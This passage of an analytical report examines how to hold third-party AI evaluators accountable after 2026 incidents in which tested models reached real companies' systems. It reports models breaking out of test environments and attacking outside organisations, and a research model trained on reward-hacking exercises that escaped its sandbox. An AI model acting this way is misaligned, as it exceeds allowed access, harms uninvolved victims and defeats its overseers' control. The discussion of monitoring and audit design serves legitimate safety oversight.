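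OpenAI (2026) attributed its case to a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Meta said its model had neither escaped a secure testing space nor carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google said it had not needed to announce the breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended and its model had stopped, though by then the model had entered three companies' systems. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the breaches showed the importance of training models to act responsibly, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

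Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the matching name to "human oversight." Irregular usually checks that fictional companies don't share names with real ones, but it missed this little-known website. Irregular also says that developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He called the fix "actually very straightforward" and said it took less than a day.

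That last remark would help anyone suing Irregular for negligence, because it is hard to argue that such a quick precaution was unreasonable to expect. The low rate of incidents is a weak defence, since Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a single release. At a rate of one incident per 10,000 runs, an evaluator that does 10,000 runs has a 63% chance of at least one incident.

The two companies also disagree about how far the problem spread. Irregular traces it to a single test scenario, while Anthropic describes three, and the logs should show which account is correct. If Anthropic is right, the open connection was a general fault in how Irregular set up its tests, and the unlucky name explains only part of the damage.

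Even so, a court would have to decide how to divide the blame between evaluator and client. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone at either company had seen unusual traffic before July 23 and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained in September that Anthropic had not answered. If the contract didn't assign the log review to either company, each could blame the other for not doing it.

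### What it cost the contractor

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23. By August 31 it had resumed external ones, after asking every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices. Those organisations must verify before each evaluation that the test environment is sealed, tell the model what it must not touch, and monitor it continuously so they can stop a run that goes too far.

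The halt was a poor penalty because it also stopped the work of evaluators who had done nothing wrong. The new practices are more useful because they address the fault directly and Anthropic can refuse to send a model to an evaluator that has not adopted them.

Irregular seems to have kept its clients. OpenAI said it would continue the partnership, and Anthropic said it looked forward to their joint work on security. Irregular told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it also looked forward to continuing. By November, no fine, lawsuit or lost client had apparently become public, though clients may have changed their terms privately. ICE similarly kept its inspection contractor after a critical report, when few others were available.

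The companies did not answer when Martin asked whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. A group called LASST sued the developer OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, which did not involve Irregular. The suit was brought under California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Developers are richer and better known than evaluators, so they will probably remain more attractive targets for lawsuits.

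A similar failure at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator that does not depend on developers' fees, suggests that client pressure was not the main cause of Irregular's failure. In July, AISI recorded 19 actions that two models took to try to compromise real people and organisations during its tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the models internet access but had not told them clearly how they could use it. Its security monitoring caught the problem within three days, and it contained the activity about an hour later, according to OpenAI. Irregular's problem lasted for months, so better monitoring would probably have helped more than a different source of funding.

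A severe penalty for such accidents could also make them harder to discover. Anthropic found its six runs because it chose to look, and it might have looked less hard if each one had meant a large fine. A regulator could avoid this by treating companies leniently when they report accidents promptly and reserving severe penalties for those that hide them. Irregular says it delayed its report until its clients had commented publicly. A legal duty to report would have prevented Irregular and its clients from choosing when to disclose.

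### Tests that miss something

Checking a sample of Irregular's runs would have been an inefficient way to find the fault. Testing whether the connection was open would have revealed it before the first run. A random 1% sample of the runs that Anthropic searched would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six runs in question. A 20% sample, the share of readings that the Gujarat researchers back-checked, would have had a 74% chance.

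Most careless tests will fail to find a danger rather than do damage themselves, which makes fault much harder to prove because the result depends on both effort and luck. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of seeing it, and one who tries 300 times has a 95% chance. The first evaluator will probably miss the danger however carefully it conducts each attempt. To prove negligence, a claimant would have to show that a competent evaluator would have tried more often, but there is no accepted number of attempts.

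Rare behaviour makes this worse, because an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs without seeing a behaviour to be 95% confident that it happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Even that result covers only the situations the evaluator thought to test.

Even developers with full access to their own models miss problems. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning that its models could misbehave so severely, and it called the field "unsettled science". A court could hardly blame an outsider with a few days' access for missing the same problem. But this excuse will weaken as methods improve. Anthropic has since added a test in which the exercise is misconfigured and the model can't succeed by any permitted route. If such tests become routine, an evaluator that leaves them out will find the omission harder to justify.

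Repeating a test on a stored copy of the model would in some ways be a better back-check than Gujarat's, because the copy does not change, while a chimney's smoke varies from day to day. But developers update their models often and withdraw old ones. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A law on AI audits could also require developers to keep a copy of every version tested, because without one an evaluator can blame any missed fault on a later update.

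### Softened findings and lost access

An evaluator that deletes a warning from a draft, as PwC did, leaves evidence. But one that fears offending a developer may avoid the subject from the start, leaving no such evidence. Evaluators have told the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that they watch what they say because they hope developers will invite them back, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

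This evidence is second-hand, from unnamed evaluators, and Bauer-Kahan was campaigning for rules on auditors. She identified no finding that an evaluator had left out. But METR's Rif Saurous has publicly described the same pressure, so the fear is probably real, whether or not it has changed any reports. If it has, developers are already penalising candour. A fine for softened reports would have to outweigh that penalty, and a regulator would struggle to prove that an evaluator had decided not to ask a question.

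Confidential evidence makes softening even harder to detect. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, points out that some assessments base their conclusions on private facts that readers can't check. A careless conclusion can then look just like a careful one. He adds that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, so losing them would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. An evaluator with other work can risk being frank, which may protect readers better than a rule against softening.

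Evaluators also have to decide how to judge a developer that refuses them access. If they make their best guess about the risk, a developer with something to hide benefits from refusing. If they assume the worst, people inside the company may dismiss the result. Buck cites AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that rated Google poorly for security partly because Google had disclosed little. Some staff at Google DeepMind found the scorecard less credible as a result. An evaluator can avoid the choice by reporting the refusal separately from its judgement of the risk.

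### Tests with too narrow a scope

An evaluator can meet every term of its contract and still miss the main danger. Pre-release tests mostly examine what a model might do once the public can use it, but in 2026 the models did harm during the tests themselves. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier work on monitoring had left out evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much an audit can establish. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but can rule out significant deception at the highest. The first level matches the best current practice, and nobody can yet audit at the top two.

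These levels would help a court by making clear what the auditor had promised. An auditor working at the first level would not be at fault just because it had believed a convincing false document. But a developer could choose the lowest level because it was cheapest, and nobody could penalise the auditor for what it had never agreed to examine. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all developers of the most advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Only a regulator or a large customer could make those minimums binding.

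A legal requirement may also change how developers treat the work. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who warns about minimum compliance, also says assessors may find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes if it sees the assessment as a legal chore. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that run tests for show to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both may be right, since a law can make a company test for specific dangers without making it curious about others.

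### Insurance for developers

Some AI disasters might happen only once, long after a careless evaluation, and cost more than any company could pay. An evaluator has little reason to fear damages for them. Weil therefore proposes requiring every developer of advanced AI to carry liability insurance. The insurer, with its own money at risk, would assess the developer's safety or hire an evaluator to do it.

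Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned down. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil thinks the arrangement still works because their customers want products that won't hurt them. Much of the harm from AI, however, could fall on people who aren't the developer's customers, and their wishes have less influence on what the developer sells.

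Under this proposal, the evaluator's client would lose money if the evaluator missed something. The threat of losing the contract, which may now encourage evaluators to be lenient, would then discourage leniency. Shavell's condition for insurance to work, that the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, would also be easier to meet if evaluators did the observing. An insurer might well have asked for proof that Irregular's test environment was sealed, since the breaches caused the kind of moderate, traceable loss that insurers already cover.

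The proposal would do much less about catastrophes, as Weil acknowledges. In a hypothetical example, a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, but the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, of which the insurer bears $1 million. A safety measure that costs $5 million a year and halves the risk would save society $50 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would not cut the premium by enough to pay for the measure.

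Weil suggests several ways to fill this gap. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones. A public body would monitor the largest risks. Every developer might have to contribute when one of them caused a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor. Courts could award punitive damages for near misses, based on the disaster that almost happened.

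The last idea could apply before a catastrophe happened, but a court would have to estimate the cost and likelihood of something that did not occur. It would also give developers a strong reason to keep near misses secret. Insurance has a related weakness even for ordinary losses, because an insurer pays only when someone makes a claim and so loses nothing from harm that nobody traces to an AI system.

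### Competing auditors

Under California's SB 813 and similar schemes, developers choose among approved private auditors. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that these auditors would compete on speed and cost and do only the minimum the government required. He compares them to credit rating agencies before 2008. Those agencies would have lost business immediately if they had been strict, while the penalties for leniency came much later and never threatened their survival. He adds that some buyers of AI systems might even prefer a developer with a lenient auditor.

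The evidence from New York's emissions stations supports Scholl, since stations with more competitors passed more cars. But it does not show that competition always has this effect. A bank buying an AI system to serve its customers could insist on an auditor with a reputation for strictness, because the bank would suffer if the system failed. Scholl's objection is stronger where the harm would fall on people who are not customers.

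Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from choosing lenient ones, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the reward for inventing better tests. That loss matters more in AI than it did in Gujarat, where the laboratories already knew how to measure pollution. A government could pay for research on new tests separately and assign only the routine audits, though someone would have to decide when a method was ready for routine use.

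### Overseeing the auditors

Brundage and colleagues list credible oversight of auditors and clear liability rules among the conditions for their plan. They also want standard contract terms that prevent audit shopping, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Several of the coauthors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would be subject to this oversight but would also gain from the demand for audits.

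An overseer would be most useful if it repeated some of the auditors' work. Financial audits seem to improve after the PCAOB inspects them, and model tests are easier to repeat than many parts of a financial audit. It would still be hard to know the right answer, because two evaluators who use the same weak method will agree even if both are wrong.

The overseer could get around this by planting a fault. New York State sent undercover inspectors to emissions stations, and an AI overseer could similarly give evaluators a model it had trained to misbehave in a known way. This looks feasible. For research, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and in simulations the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. If competitors were finding the planted faults, an evaluator that often missed them could not blame unsettled methods.

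Weil doubts that a government could supervise auditors well. He argues that if an agency had enough expertise to second-guess them, there would be much less reason to use private auditors. But checking one audit in twenty takes far fewer experts than doing all twenty. The British and American testing institutes already employ such experts, though they see developers' models under voluntary agreements and would need legal powers instead.

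A legislature could also offer evaluators a safe harbour from damages if they met certain conditions, which might include sealing the test environment, keeping full logs, disclosing any limits on access and reporting their own mistakes. A small evaluator could then take on a risky model without fearing ruin over a danger that no competent test would have found. Weil's objection to legal shields for developers applies here too, because an evaluator might do only what earned the protection. Basing the safe harbour partly on how well the evaluator detected planted faults would reduce that problem, because it could not pass such a test through paperwork alone.

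### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool. Anthropic has endorsed the idea, according to Jefferson Public Radio. It would prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient report with another fee.

A pool would not take away the developer's control over access, which puts pressure even on evaluators that take no fees, such as METR. The pool would therefore need the power to decide who gets access, as the researchers had in Gujarat. A developer could agree to this in advance by contract, but it could withdraw when it disliked an evaluator, so a legal duty would be more dependable.

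### Several evaluators at once

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. Disagreements between the groups would expose mistakes that a reader of a single report could not see.

Suppose each of three evaluators has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is about 97%. If they all use the same method and miss the same things, that chance may still be only 70%. The benefit of using several evaluators depends on choosing ones that work differently.

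Using several evaluators would also give a regulator a fairer basis for penalties. A careful evaluator in this example misses three flaws in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove carelessness. But if one group found only 5 of 20 flaws while the others each found about 14, bad luck would be unlikely to explain the gap.

A developer that used several evaluators would find it harder to punish one for criticism if the others had reported the same problem. It would also have to share its secrets with more people, which raises the risk of a leak. Extra evaluators don't protect against mistakes by a shared supplier. Four developers relied on Irregular, and its mistake affected them all.

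### Small evaluators with few clients

Most of the evidence on penalties comes from markets with many clients, where a financial auditor that is lenient with one client risks its reputation with hundreds of others. An AI evaluator may have only four or five clients, all of them developers that would like a favourable result. It therefore has fewer other relationships to protect, and losing one client could cost it a fifth of its income. The whole organisation then faces the conflict that Ehrmann and Prinz described for the local partner of a large audit firm.

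Random assignment would help less in AI evaluation than in Gujarat's audit scheme because there are far fewer developers than there were factories. Gujarat's scheme had hundreds of factories, so an auditor that angered one was unlikely to be assigned to it again soon. If five developers each needed one evaluation and an evaluator were assigned one of the five at random, it would have a one in five chance of returning to the developer it had just criticised.

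Large damages would also have less effect. Irregular has raised $80 million from investors and could pay a moderate award, but many evaluators are small non-profits that could not. Heavy liability would probably lead some to stop testing the most dangerous models, and developers would struggle to replace them because only a few dozen such organisations exist. The credit rating agencies forced a regulator to back down by refusing to let companies use their ratings, because nobody else could do the work. A small evaluator that refused to test models would have less power, but its absence might do more harm.

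Auditors report more accurately when they expect someone to check their work, and this is the finding from Gujarat that carries over best to AI evaluation. The effect does not depend on how many clients auditors have or how much money they could lose, and it applies well to faults that an outsider can verify, such as an open internet connection or a test that never took place. It will be hard to learn whether penalties improve AI evaluation by the methods used for financial audits, because those studies compared thousands of companies and there are only a handful of AI developers. Researchers will need to measure evaluators' accuracy directly.
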